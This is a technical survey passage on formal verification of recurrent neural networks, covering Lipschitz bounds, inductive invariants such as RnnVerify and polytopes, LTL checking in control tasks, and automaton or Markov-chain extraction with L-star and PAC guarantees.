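The bars denote Euclidean length, and the vector on the right contains the changes at all time steps. Any L that satisfies the inequality for every pair of runs is a Lipschitz constant. Unlike the LSTM certificates, this constant is not tied to one recorded sequence or to a known initial state. Errors in the initial state matter in controllers that restart their model often, because they have little time to fade.

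The proof unrolls the network and uses a property of tanh. If the input changes by Δv, the output changes by Δφ in the same direction and by no more than Δv, so Δφ·(Δφ − Δv) ≤ 0. There is one such inequality for each unit at each time step. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, then weights the inequalities to find the smallest L they can prove. This is a relaxation because many functions other than tanh satisfy the same inequalities.

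A single unit shows how L depends on sequence length:

```
h_t = tanh(0.9·h_(t-1) + 0.2·x_t)
```

The slope of tanh is largest at zero, where it is 1. By step N, a change in the initial state is therefore multiplied by at most 0.9^N, and a change in the input at step k by at most 0.2·0.9^(N−k). The smallest valid L is the square root of the sum of the squares of these factors, which is 0.92 for one step, 0.55 for ten steps and 0.46 for long sequences. L falls because the initial state, which has the largest effect at first, matters less as the sequence gets longer.

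If the recurrent weight were 1.1 instead of 0.9, L would grow without limit. It also grows in the toy network, whose recurrent weight is 1 and whose smallest L is √(N + 1). Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore train their networks so that W_h shortens every vector, which is enough to keep L finite over any horizon.

The method was tested on 100 networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks. A gradient search for the pairs of runs with the strongest reaction gave a lower bound on the true constant. The certified L was less than 1% above this bound at one step and about 30% above it for long sequences. Both values fell at first and levelled off after roughly ten steps. Tests on ten million random pairs found much weaker reactions in long sequences, so random testing makes a network look less sensitive than it is.

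But the error bound can grow with sequence length even when L and the noise at each step stay the same, because L multiplies the total change over the whole sequence. If noise changes each of 100 inputs to the single unit by ε, the total change is 10ε, and L = 0.46 gives an output error bound of 4.6ε. The output can actually change by only about 2ε, because the effect of older inputs fades. At 400 steps, the bound would be 9.2ε, but the true maximum would still be about 2ε.

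The constant also covers only the last output, so covering every output in a 100-step sequence requires 100 programs, one for each length. Restricting the inputs to their normal range between −1 and 1 reduced L by just 1.1% on average.

### Recurrent networks in general-purpose verifiers

Any verifier for feed-forward networks can in principle check an RNN unrolled over a fixed number of time steps, if it supports the necessary operations. For an LSTM, these include sigmoid, tanh and products of computed values.

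NNV supports plain ReLU RNNs through the star method of Tran and colleagues, who in 2023 left LSTMs and GRUs for future work. Zhang and Xu compute the ranges of their recurrent units with CROWN, the linear-bound method behind the verifiers auto_LiRPA and alpha-beta-CROWN. RnnVerify first replaces the recurrent network with a feed-forward over-approximation, then uses Marabou, an SMT solver for neural networks, as its back end.

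Branch-and-bound verifiers split a problem into cases. Most split at ReLUs, which an LSTM does not have. Lin and Hong cite work by Shi and colleagues (2025) that extends branch-and-bound to general nonlinear functions. Their method can split the range of either factor in an LSTM's products, as well as the inputs of its sigmoids and tanhs.

Results from these tools are hard to compare. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition that runs verifiers on the same hardware, with standard file formats for networks and properties. Studies of recurrent networks rarely share such a setup. Lin and Hong, Zhang and Xu, and Hamelbeck and Schiffer all trained their own test networks, and they measured different things, namely certified radius, reachable sets and sensitivity. A separate yearly comparison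 of verification tools for closed loops still defined the controller as a feed-forward network in 2026.

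## Proving properties for every time step with invariants

Unrolling, linear bounds and star sets all follow a run step by step, so their cost or their error grows with the horizon. An inductive invariant avoids this. It is a set of states that contains the starting state and that no step can leave, so every state the system ever reaches lies inside it. A proof of this kind takes three checks:

1. The starting state is in the set.
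2. One step from any state in the set, with any allowed input, leads back into the set.
3. No state in the set violates the property.

Each check needs at most one copy of the network, even if the system runs forever. For the toy network in the environment where an output above 6 is followed by a negative input, the set of totals from 0 to 9 passes all three checks, which proves that the output never exceeds 9.

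Finding the set is the hard part, because a property can be true without being inductive. Suppose a cart never leaves its track because its controller always brakes in time. The set "on the track" fails the second check because it includes a cart just short of the end and moving at full speed. No run reaches that state, but the check covers every state in the set. A working invariant has to exclude such states, for instance by limiting the speed near the ends. If the controller is recurrent, the invariant also has to limit the hidden state. Verification over an unbounded number of time steps is undecidable, so no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every safe system.

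### RnnVerify: a bound that grows with time

Jacoby and colleagues turn a query about a recurrent network into queries about a feed-forward network of almost the same size. Their tool, RnnVerify, removes the recurrent connections, supplies each stored value as an ordinary input, m, and adds an input, t, for the time step. They call the result a snapshot network because it describes the RNN at a single moment. Without further constraints, m could take any value, so RnnVerify adds a bound on m that depends on t.

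In the toy network, the stored value at step t is the output of step t − 1, and the bound is m ≤ 3(t − 1). The three checks are short:

- At step 1, the stored value and the bound are both 0.
- If m ≤ 3(t − 1) and the input is at most 3, then ReLU(m + x) is at most 3t, which is the bound for the next step.
- Up to step 5, m is at most 12, so the output is at most 15 and cannot reach 16.

The first check is trivial, and RnnVerify sends the other two to the solver Marabou. It doesn't matter how RnnVerify chose the bound, because a wrong bound fails the second check.

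RnnVerify uses binary search to find α in a bound of the form m ≤ α(t − 1), with a similar lower bound. α is too small if the step check fails, and too large if the step check succeeds but the property check fails. In the example, any α from 3 up to just below 3.25 works. A search from −100 to 100 tries 0, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and then 3.125, which proves the property. If the search ends without a proof, the property may be false, or it may be true but need a bound of another form.

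A straight line through zero is often the wrong shape. Take a unit that keeps half of its value at each step:

```
h_t = ReLU(0.5·h_(t-1) + x_t),   h_0 = 0,   x_t between −3 and 3
```

Its largest possible output is 3 at the first step, 4.5 at the second and 5.25 at the third, and it never exceeds 6. The constant bound h ≤ 6 is inductive, since 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. But RnnVerify's line has to cover the value 3 after one step, so its slope α is at least 3. Even with α = 3, the line allows a stored value of 297 at step 100 and therefore an output of 151.5, about 25 times the true maximum. Jacoby and colleagues also found in their experiments that the bounds kept rising with t although the neurons' values mostly did not.

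### Several memory units

If each layer has one memory unit, RnnVerify works through the layers in order, using the bounds it has already proved for earlier layers. It can still fail to prove a simple property that is true. In one of the paper's examples, a second unit adds up the outputs of the toy network and must stay below 60. Over five steps, it can reach 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45.

Jacoby and colleagues propose the bound 9(t − 1) for the second unit's stored value and justify it by adding up the whole history. The bound is true but not inductive, because at step 4 it allows a stored value of 27, to which the first unit can add 12, and the sum of 39 exceeds the next bound, 36. The smallest slope that passes the step check is 12, but it allows an output of 48 + 15 = 63 at step 5, so no bound of this form proves the requirement.

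Units in the same layer are harder still, because each unit's bound depends on the others. Here is a layer with two units, adapted from another of the paper's examples, with x again between −3 and 3:

```
v_1 = ReLU( m_1 + m_2 − x)
v_2 = ReLU(−m_1 + m_2 + x)
```

Suppose the slopes are 8 for m_1 and 0 for m_2. The bound on m_1 passes the step check, because 8(t − 1) + 3 is less than 8t. The bound on m_2 fails, because v_2 can be 3 after one step. Raising the slope for m_2 to 3 fixes that bound but breaks the one on m_1. At step 3, m_1 can now be 16 and m_2 can be 6, so v_1 can be 25, which exceeds its bound of 24. A slope of 9 for m_1 is enough for three steps, but T steps need a slope of 3T.

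Binary search can't adjust several slopes that depend on each other, so RnnVerify uses a MILP solver to find all the slopes in a layer at once, minimising the total width of the bounds. If these bounds don't prove the property, RnnVerify requires slightly tighter ones and tries again, for a limited number of rounds. The MILP must include the constraints for every time step up to the horizon, but it covers only one layer at a time, and Jacoby and colleagues report that solving it was never the bottleneck.

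### The speaker-recognition experiment

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six ReLU networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. Each network has about 220 neurons, but most have no memory, because the one or two recurrent layers of 2 to 8 units are followed by five ordinary layers of 32. For 25 inputs and every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, they checked whether changing the input by up to 0.01 could make the second-placed speaker overtake the first.

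Of these 2,850 queries, RnnVerify proved 1,919, or 67%, and the other 931 were inconclusive. (Tran and colleagues' later comparison credits it with 2,191.) The success rate depends heavily on the number of memory units:

| Recurrent units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | All horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 of 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 of 475 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
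| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

With two units per layer, every proof succeeds. With eight units in one layer, RnnVerify proves all 25 queries at two steps, 5 at three steps and 2 from four steps on. Some of the inconclusive inputs may be vulnerable, but the sudden drop is consistent with the problem of interdependent slopes.

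Running time was less of a problem. The median query took 5.4 seconds, the average 49 seconds and the slowest about an hour and a half. Marabou's checks of candidate invariants accounted for 85% of the total time. On a separate, smaller network, RnnVerify proved a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, had not finished after 24 hours.

The queries were easier than real speech, though, because each of the 25 inputs stayed constant over time, apart from the perturbation, while a voice changes from one frame to the next. The snapshot network has no separate input range for each step, so the basic method needs either the same range throughout or one that changes linearly with t. A recording whose values rise and fall would need a range wide enough for all its frames, or extra neurons to encode a more complicated condition.

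The proofs also concern only the second-placed speaker, so they don't rule out that a third speaker wins. Tran and colleagues, using exact star sets, found counterexamples for inputs that RnnVerify had reported as robust. Some of these counterexamples might be compatible with RnnVerify's proofs, because a third speaker might score highest in them. Numerical errors could also explain some of the disagreement, since Jacoby and colleagues themselves traced a few irregular results to instability in the solvers.

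An invariant doesn't need a limit on the number of time steps, but RnnVerify has the user set one, and a proof for 20 steps does not cover step 21. Because the bounds keep widening, RnnVerify usually proves fewer properties when the limit is higher.

Jacoby and colleagues left LSTMs and GRUs to future work. In 2026, Marzari and Marchesini wrote that precise invariants for nonlinear networks are still hard to compute and that the results are often conservative.

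### Polytope invariants

RnnVerify bounds each stored value separately, so its invariant at any given time is a box. A polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, can also express relationships between units. An invariant for the rotating network from the previous section, which turns a pair of values by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth, must express such relationships. Although both values fade to zero, no box that contains the starting square is an invariant, whereas an octagon can be. After one step, any square box extends 27% beyond its original bounds, and changing the box's proportions doesn't help.

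In 2020, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, searched for such shapes by growing them:

1. Take a polytope P of hidden states and compute its image after one step.
2. If the image lies inside P, then P is an invariant.
3. Otherwise, enlarge P to cover the image and repeat.
4. If P grows into the unsafe region, give up on it, move forward one step exactly and try again from there.

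For the rotating network, P starts as the square with corners at (±1, ±1). Its image is a diamond with corners on the axes, 1.27 from the centre. The smallest convex shape that covers both is an octagon, which contains its own image. Enlarging P once, from the square to the octagon, therefore proves that neither value ever exceeds 1.28.

The result depends on how the verifier enlarges P. Computing the smallest convex cover takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues push the existing faces of P outwards until they enclose the image. In this example, that only turns the square into a larger square, and the search never succeeds. A polytope with more faces can fit more closely, but a failed search doesn't show that no invariant exists.

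Their networks come from neuroscience, where researchers train RNNs on the random dot motion task and compare them with human and animal subjects. In this task, a subject watches a cloud of moving dots and then looks left or right to report the overall direction. The RNN here has just 7 hidden neurons but runs for 110 steps: 10 of waiting, 50 of noisy evidence and 50 in which it has to respond. The network counts as having decided only if its last ten outputs are all at least 0.5 or all at most −0.5.

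This structure suits invariants because the rules for the inputs stay the same throughout each phase. Zhang and colleagues look for one invariant for the evidence phase and another for the response phase. For the waiting phase, they compute the state at its end directly because the inputs are constant.

The main query was whether the network always makes the right choice when all the evidence lies in a given range on one side of zero. The experiments covered 30 ranges, with a limit of 100 minutes each. The property failed for three ranges and held for the other 27. The table compares the invariant method with exact polytope propagation and with the two modes of NNV, which uses star sets. Intervals alone could solve the 19 ranges listed as easy.

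| Method | Easy (19) | Hard, positive evidence (8) | Hard, negative evidence (3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes with invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 | 27 |
| Polytopes without invariants | 19 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| NNV, exact | 16 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| NNV, approximate | 19 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

The number of polytopes grows rapidly with positive evidence, because each step can cut a polytope into several pieces. An invariant helps because the verifier can stop following any piece that lies inside it. With negative evidence, the polytopes become too complicated, with around 100,000 faces within the first 15 steps. Star sets don't list their faces, and NNV solved these three ranges in half a second each.

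Another query combined both difficulties. The question was whether one strong contrary sample among the first four could overturn otherwise consistent evidence. The answer helps show whether a decision-maker accumulates evidence or reacts to single spikes. Invariants solved 23 of 48 cases, taking 804 seconds on average, and NNV's exact mode solved 29, taking 30 seconds on average.

All these tools use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so small numerical errors could affect a proof. Zhang and colleagues also tried SPACER, a model checker that uses exact arithmetic, but it took more than 20 hours on variants of the main query, even though the networks had only seven neurons and they had trained them specifically to be easy to verify.

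### Always, eventually and until

For a closed loop, Hosseini and Lomuscio proposed a simple test for requirements of the form "always C", using C itself as the candidate invariant for the environment. The test assumes that every observation comes from a state in C, computes all the actions the network could choose at any time, and checks that none of them leads out of C. The test is sound, but it fails for the cart that always brakes in time, because C includes states where the cart is at full speed near the end of the track.

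Hosseini and colleagues instead search for an invariant. In 2025 they extended the approach to the other LTL operators. They combine three methods, each of which works only for certain questions.

One method is to check all runs up to a fixed number of steps, such as 20. This proves "eventually C" if the condition C occurs on every run within those steps, and disproves "always C" if C fails on some run. It cannot disprove "eventually C" or prove "always C", because C might first occur, or first fail, at step 21.

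A lasso is a run that avoids C and returns to an earlier state. It refutes "eventually C" because the environment can repeat its choices and keep the run in the loop forever. In the toy network, an input of 0 at every step keeps the output at 0, which refutes "the output eventually exceeds 6". Both the hidden state and the environment's state must return to their earlier values, because an agent in the same place with a different memory may act differently. The search for a lasso also needs exact sets of states, since an over-approximation could contain a loop that no run follows.

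The published algorithm can report a lasso that does not exist. It computes the set of states that C-avoiding runs can occupy at each step and reports a lasso when the sets for two different steps overlap, but the shared state may belong to two different runs. Take a counter that starts at 0 or 1 and rises by 1 at each step. It can be at 0 or 1 initially and at 1 or 2 a step later, so the sets overlap at 1, although no run returns to an earlier value. The algorithm would therefore reject the true requirement "the counter eventually reaches 10". This is easy to fix in a MILP by adding a constraint that a single run has the same state at both steps.

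Invariants prove "always C". They can also refute "eventually C" by proving that C never occurs, even when there is no lasso (a run that ends in a repeating cycle). For example, a value that starts at 1 and halves at each step never repeats, but the invariant "greater than 0" proves that it never reaches 0.

The table shows which answers each method can give. Any of the methods may also return "unknown". "A until B" means that B eventually occurs and A holds up to then. "A releases B" means that B holds up to and including the moment when A first holds, or forever if A never does.

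| Requirement | Can prove it | Can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| always C | invariants | fixed number of steps |
| eventually C | fixed number of steps | lassos, invariants |
| A until B | fixed number of steps | fixed number of steps, lassos, invariants |
| A releases B | fixed number of steps, invariants | fixed number of steps, lassos |

Their experiments put a time limit on both operators when a requirement nests one inside the other, as in "eventually reach a landmark and then always stay there".

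### The smallest and the largest invariant

Hosseini and colleagues search for an invariant from two directions at once. In one direction, the algorithm builds the smallest invariant, which is the set of all reachable states. It starts with the initial states and adds those reachable in one more step, until a step adds nothing new.

The search for the largest invariant starts with every state, reachable or not, and computes the set of states the system could be in after one step, two steps and so on. If C holds everywhere in one of these sets, it holds from that step on, no matter where the system started. The algorithm then needs to check only the earlier steps from the real starting states.

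Each search succeeds in some cases where the other never ends. In the environment with negative inputs after high outputs, the toy network's reachable totals are 0, then 0 to 3, 0 to 6 and 0 to 9. The next step adds no new totals, so the smallest invariant is complete. The other search never ends in this environment, because the negative inputs can be close to zero. If the state space includes totals up to 100, a total near 100 can still be near 100 many steps later.

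The unit that halves its value behaves in the opposite way. Its reachable maximum rises from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25 and keeps approaching 6, so each step adds new states. But if the state space runs from 0 to 100, the maximum from an arbitrary start falls to 53, 29.5, 17.75 and so on, dropping below 7 after seven steps. Together, these bounds prove that the output never exceeds 7.

### Cart Pole and Pendulum

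Hosseini and colleagues tested "always" requirements on Cart Pole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The pole starts upright, with the cart in the middle of the track. The pole's angle must never exceed ε, and the cart must never move more than 1 from the centre. As written, the formula limits the tilt on one side only. They tried three ReLU networks and four values of ε from π/40 to π/10, with a maximum depth of 9 steps and a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

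The network with one layer of 16 units failed at every limit, which the search showed in under three seconds. The network with two layers of 16 units passed at every limit, in 5 to 12 seconds. With one layer of 32 units, the search found a smallest invariant for π/40 in 41 seconds, took 7,571 seconds at π/20, and timed out at π/30 and π/10. These last results are strange, because a pole that always stays within π/40 also stays within the looser limits, so the π/40 proof should have settled all four cases.

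The fast proofs for the two-layer network are also hard to accept. For three of the four limits, the paper reports that the search found a largest invariant at depth 1. That would mean that the cart, starting from any state in the state space, is within 1 of the centre after at most one step. But the state space includes positions up to 4.8, and a cart at rest at 4 is still there one step later. Either the search started from a smaller set of states than the paper describes, or the piecewise-linear model of the task is wrong, or the implementation has an error.

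The test of "eventually" used Pendulum, the task from the RNSVerify experiment, but here the agent has to swing the pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. Its tip must eventually reach a height of at least 1 − ε, where 1 is fully upright. The test again used three networks and four limits, with ε from 0.15 down to 0.01 and a maximum depth of 20.

Five of the twelve queries stopped before step 20 with a definite answer. Four went to the full depth, where the result is "unknown" unless the last step settles it, and three timed out. Queries took between half a minute and three minutes on a network with 10 recurrent units, and between 36 minutes and almost two hours with 20 units. With two layers of 10, the query with the loosest limit took 2.4 hours and the other three timed out. Interval bounds alone settled none of the twelve, so every answer depended on the exact MILP encoding.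 Any refutation among these answers also needs a check that a single run returns to the same state, because the starting position is uncertain and the published lasso test can go wrong in that case.

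## Replacing the network by a learned finite-state model

Another approach is to build a small automaton that imitates the network and check the automaton instead. This approach suits networks that read symbols from a finite alphabet, such as letters, log messages or button clicks, and accept or reject each sequence. The usual model is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has finitely many states, some of them accepting, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol.

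A model checker can check a DFA learned from the network against a specification for sequences of every length. The result applies to the network only to the extent that the DFA and the network agree. This matters because the network stays in use, whereas a controller extracted from an agent replaces the network.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the simplest kind of extraction on networks that track whether a count is odd or even. It treats each hidden vector as a state and merges two sequences if they lead to the same vector. In most networks, different sequences lead to slightly different vectors, so older methods group nearby vectors. In 1996, for example, Omlin and Giles divided every hidden dimension into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per dimension, this splits the hidden space of a network with 50 hidden units into 2^50 cells.

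### Learning an automaton by queries

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L-star learns an automaton through two kinds of query, without access to the network's hidden state. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given sequence by running the network on it. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same sequences as the network and, if not, must return a sequence on which they differ.

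For example, let the toy network read the symbols u (input 1) and d (input −1), and let it accept a sequence when its output is 0. L-star then proceeds as follows:

1. The network accepts the empty sequence and d, but rejects u. The automaton therefore needs at least two states, "zero" and "positive".
2. The network accepts ud and rejects uu. A two-state automaton fits all these answers if u always leads to "positive" and d always leads to "zero".
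3. The equivalence query returns uud. The automaton accepts it because it ends in d, but the network's output is 1.
4. L-star now also tests what happens when d follows each sequence. This separates u from uu:

```
sequence    accepted?    accepted after a further d?    state
(empty)     yes          yes                            0
u           no           yes                            1
uu          no           no                             2 or more
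```

The new automaton has three states and differs from the network on uuudd, where it reaches 0 and the network reaches 1. Each further counterexample adds another state, and the search never ends because the network can count without limit.

If the target is a finite automaton and every query gets a correct answer, L-star finds the smallest such automaton in polynomially many steps. But equivalence queries are generally intractable for a network. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) answer them approximately by comparing the proposed automaton with a coarse partition of the hidden states.

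The partition starts as a single cell. The algorithm runs the network and the automaton in parallel and looks for two sequences that reach the same cell but different automaton states. In the example, u and uu might share a cell but reach different states of the three-state automaton. Adding d to each distinguishes these states, since the automaton accepts ud and rejects uud. The algorithm then runs ud and uud on the network. If the network classifies either sequence differently from the automaton, that sequence is a counterexample. Here both classifications match, so the cell was too coarse, and the algorithm splits it to separate the hidden states reached by u and uu.

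Every counterexample found this way is real, because the algorithm has run it on the network. If the search finds none, the automaton may still be wrong, because the partition's transitions come from one sample per cell and other hidden states in the same cell may behave differently.

Weiss and colleagues trained GRUs with two layers of 50, 100 or 500 units on random languages, each defined by a DFA with 10 states. In eight of nine runs, the extracted automaton had 10 or 11 states, and it agreed with its network on about 99.9% of random sequences of length 1,000. Extraction took at most 30 seconds. On the same networks, the equal-interval method did not finish within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

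The method also exposed errors that testing had missed. One LSTM, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, but extraction soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. However, after 178 seconds the proposed automaton had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

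L-star needs only yes/no answers, so it can also be applied to other architectures. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends the method to transformers.

### Checking the property while learning

An accurate automaton of the whole network may be unnecessary if the aim is to check one property. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, check each automaton that L-star proposes, starting with the smallest:

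1. A model checker looks for a sequence that the automaton accepts and the specification forbids.
2. If it finds one, the algorithm runs the sequence on the network. If the network also accepts it, the property is false. If not, the counterexample is spurious, and L-star uses it to correct the automaton.
3. If the model checker finds none, the algorithm draws random sequences and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Any such sequence goes back to L-star. If there is none in the sample, the algorithm reports "property satisfied".

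Suppose the toy network must never accept a sequence that ends in uud. The two-state automaton accepts uud itself, but the network rejects it, so this counterexample is spurious. The three-state automaton rejects every sequence that ends in uud, so it passes the model checker. The random test then finds nothing, because the network accepts no sequence that this automaton rejects. The automaton still wrongly accepts uuudd, but this is harmless because it only has to accept everything the network accepts.

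Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. Statistical checking tests random sequences directly against the specification, while extraction before checking learns an automaton and then model-checks it. The benchmark consisted of 30 LSTMs trained on random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols. The largest networks had several layers and up to 600 hidden units. The comparison used 138 specifications and limited each query to ten minutes.

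| Method | Average time | Average counterexample length | Violations found | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical checking | 92 s | 111 | 122 | 286,063 |
| Extraction before checking | 444 s | 7 | 30 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 11 | 109 | 28,318 |

The final automaton averaged 26 states with the property-directed method and 319 with the method that extracts an automaton before checking the property. But the property-directed method missed at least 13 violations that statistical checking found.

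Short counterexamples are easier to understand, and an automaton can also show how to extend them. In one case the network wrongly accepted abcee, and the sequence abce formed a loop in the automaton. The network also wrongly accepted every sequence made by repeating this loop, up to 100 times. An automatic version of this search found repeating errors for 81 of the 109 violations.

Another test used seven networks that recognise contact sequences, which are chains of people who met in the right order for a disease to spread. The specification allowed any chain in which every two adjacent people had met at some time. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data, yet all seven violated the specification. Property-directed checking took 0.41 seconds on average and needed an automaton with only two states. Extracting an automaton before checking took 656 seconds. Plain statistical checking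 was almost as fast as property-directed checking, at 0.48 seconds, but its counterexamples were longer.

The same algorithm can check robustness to inserted, deleted or replaced symbols, since a finite automaton can describe all sequences within a fixed number of such edits. It covers some of the timing changes that ε-based LSTM certificates do not. In tests on two simple languages, with up to five changes per sequence, property-directed checking took 16 seconds on average and direct sampling took 24. All methods classified the networks as robust.

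### What the probabilistic guarantee covers

A verdict of "property satisfied" means that, with confidence at least 1 − γ, a random sequence violates the property with probability below ε. This statistical guarantee is called probably approximately correct (PAC).

The number of tests follows from a short calculation. If a random sequence reveals an error with probability at least ε, then m independent tests all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). To keep this chance below γ, it is enough to test

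```
m ≥ ln(1/γ) / ε
```

sequences. The benchmark used ε = γ = 0.0005, which gives 15,202. Property-directed checking repeats the test whenever it has a new automaton, so the k-th test gets only γ/2^k of the allowed risk. All the tests together then stay within γ, at a cost of about 1,400 extra samples per round.

Testing 15,202 sequences directly against the specification would give the same ε and γ, so learning the automaton does not strengthen this guarantee. The automaton does help find violations, because a model checker searches all of the automaton's paths, including ones that random sampling would rarely hit.

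The benchmark also makes statistical checking look slower than it has to be. The published version uses 16.6 million samples, a number given by the formula ln(2/γ)/(2ε²), which is suited to estimating a failure rate rather than ruling out a large one. The other two methods use the shorter test. This probably explains why statistical checking found more violations and part of why it took longer.

The probability in the guarantee applies to artificial sequences. By default, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate these sequences by choosing every symbol with equal probability and stopping with a fixed probability at each step. Real log files and sentences are distributed very differently, so a network could fail on a large share of real inputs and still pass verification.

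The meaning of the guarantee also depends on how the sequences are drawn. If they are sampled from the proposed automaton, the guarantee concerns sequences typical of that automaton. In the experiments, this method found 109 violations, compared with 94 for ordinary random sampling. A guided search for sequences near the network's decision boundary found only 30, and the calculation above does not apply to it because its samples are not independent.

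In *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, Vengertsev and Sherman use sampling to estimate how often networks satisfy LTL properties. For two networks that predict the next character, they judge the rates too low to call either one safe.

### Learning only the violations

In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) present an on-the-fly method that uses L-star to learn the set of violations without building a model of the network. A violation is a sequence that the network accepts and the property forbids. To answer a membership query, the method runs the network and the property check on the same sequence and combines the two results.

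If the property holds, there are no violations, so L-star only has to learn a one-state automaton that rejects every sequence. This can be much easier than learning the network's full behaviour. If the learned automaton accepts any sequence, the network has certainly violated the property, because L-star adds an accepting state only after a membership query has returned "yes". If no finite automaton recognises exactly the set of violations, meaning that the set is not a regular language, a limit on the number of states stops the search.

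Mayr and colleagues demonstrate the advantage of the on-the-fly method on a network that models a car's cruise control. The property they check limits when the driver can brake. Extracting an automaton first and then checking it took more than a minute on average, and several of the automata violated the property. The network rejected all the counterexamples, and two million further samples for each of these automata produced none that it accepted. The on-the-fly method found no violation and took less than a second.

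In another case, the network classified DNA sequences by whether they contain a TATA-box, a short pattern that marks where a gene's transcription starts. Extraction always timed out, while the on-the-fly method reported the property satisfied in about 15 minutes, with ε and γ at 0.0001. But L-star has nothing to learn until a violation turns up, so this result is only as strong as random testing on 105,967 sequences.

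The learned automaton is more useful when the property is false. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on an online shop's click sequences, some of them deliberately faulty. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted purchases with an empty shopping cart. The automaton showed that this happened after a customer opened a session and listed the products. Completing the automaton took one and a half to three minutes on average.

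The property can be another network, since it only has to give a yes or no for each sequence. In one experiment, two LSTM networks passed a check against the same language. The method then learned where they disagreed and found that one rejected the empty sequence. Equivalence is undecidable in general, but a single disagreement disproves it.

### Markov chains from recorded hidden states

Speech and text classifiers often have far too many behaviours for a compact DFA. In 2019, Du, Xie and colleagues, in *DeepStellar*, summarised such networks with a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next state from the current state alone:

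1. Run the network on its training data and record every hidden state.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which these vectors vary most, and keep only those.
3. Divide each direction into equal intervals. Every cell of the resulting grid becomes one state of the chain.
4. Count how often the recorded runs move from one cell to another, and turn the counts into probabilities.

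Other methods group the hidden states by clustering instead of using a fixed grid. With either approach, one can measure the similarity of two runs by dividing the number of cells that both visit by the number that at least one visits. For recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", the similarity is 0.71.

Du and colleagues use these similarities to detect adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. They report detecting 97% of them for image classifiers and 89% for speech recognition. The chain also shows which cells a set of tests has not visited. Choosing new tests to reach those cells produced three times as many adversarial inputs as random testing.

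These uses do not require the chain to match the network exactly, but a proof would. Suppose a chain for the toy network groups outputs 1 and 2 into one cell, and 3 and 4 into the next. Recorded runs move from 0 to the lower cell and from there to the upper one, so the chain can reach the upper cell after two steps of u, while the network needs three. The chain can also miss real behaviour. If no recorded run rises above 4, the chain has no cell for 5, which the network would reach with one more u. A model checker applied to this chain could therefore report a false alarm or overlook a real failure.

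*Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) estimates robustness with a Markov decision process, whose transition probabilities also depend on the input symbol. Each transition stores how often the output stays the same when the symbol changes. For example, if "that" in a film review can become "the", "that" or "this" with equal probability, and two of the three leave the output positive, the score is 2/3. If the model's estimate differs too much from the result of direct sampling, the algorithm splits a state and tries again.

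Once the model exists, Marble takes 0.03 seconds per input, compared with 52.8 minutes for POPQORN. However, POPQORN gives a guaranteed bound, while Marble gives an estimate that applies only to new inputs that resemble the training data.

More recent work extends these models to text generators. *LUNA* (2023) builds abstract state models of large language models to analyse their quality. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a Markov chain by following a model's possible outputs one symbol at a time and cutting off unlikely branches. A theorem bounds the resulting error. For example, if the discarded branches have a total probability of 0.02, the true probability of a forbidden output can exceed the calculated one by at most 0.02. This is much closer to a proof than counting transitions in recorded runs, but the number of branches limits how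 far the search can go.

### From a learned model to a proof

To use a learned automaton in a proof about the network, a verifier has to show that the automaton accepts everything the network accepts. For the toy network and its three-state automaton, the invariant c ≤ h is enough, where c is the automaton's count (with 2 standing for "2 or more") and h is the network's output. Both start at 0. A step u raises h by 1 and c by at most 1, and a step d lowers each by 1 unless it is already 0, so the invariant always holds. Whenever the network accepts, h is 0, so c is also 0 and the automaton accepts too.

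This proves the property for sequences of every length, without random tests. But for a trained LSTM, someone would have to find a similar relationship between the automaton's states and hundreds of hidden values. Checking a proposed rule can also be hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that most such checks are coNP-complete for ReLU networks, as is proving safety at a fixed horizon.

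*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) extracts logical rules from small trained circuits and proves that the rules match the circuits on all declared inputs. The method divides the inputs into cases and, for each case, computes intervals that are certain to contain the circuit's values. In one example, the output is about −8.4 for anyone without a father in the data and about 15.4 for anyone with one, so its sign matches the extracted rule "has a father" on every declared input. The method fails if an interval contains both negative and positive values, which is likely to happen more often as interval errors build up.

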